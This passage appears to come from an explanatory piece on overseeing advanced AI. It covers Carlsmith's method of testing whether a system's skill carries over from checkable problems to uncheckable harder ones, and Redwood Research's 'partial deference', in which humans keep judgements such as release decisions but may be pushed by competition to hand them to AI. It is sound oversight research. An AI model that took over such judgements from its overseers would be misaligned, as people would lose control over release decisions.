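Carlsmith suggests some indirect evidence. If people can check answers to problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, harder level, they can train a system on the easiest problems and test it on the next level. Success there is a reason to expect success on the hardest problems, though nobody can confirm it. For questions about the future of society, researchers could ask a system to predict what happens in a simulated civilisation. Real societies are far more complicated, so such a test would show little about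 whether the system's forecasts of the real future are sound.

Developers can rely on AI systems for some tasks and keep doing others themselves, an approach Redwood Research describes as partial deference. Blind tests could help them decide which tasks to hand over, and people could keep the judgements that no test covers, such as whether the evidence is good enough to release a model. But Redwood Research expects that human work could quickly become too slow to compete, which would pressure developers to hand over those judgements too.
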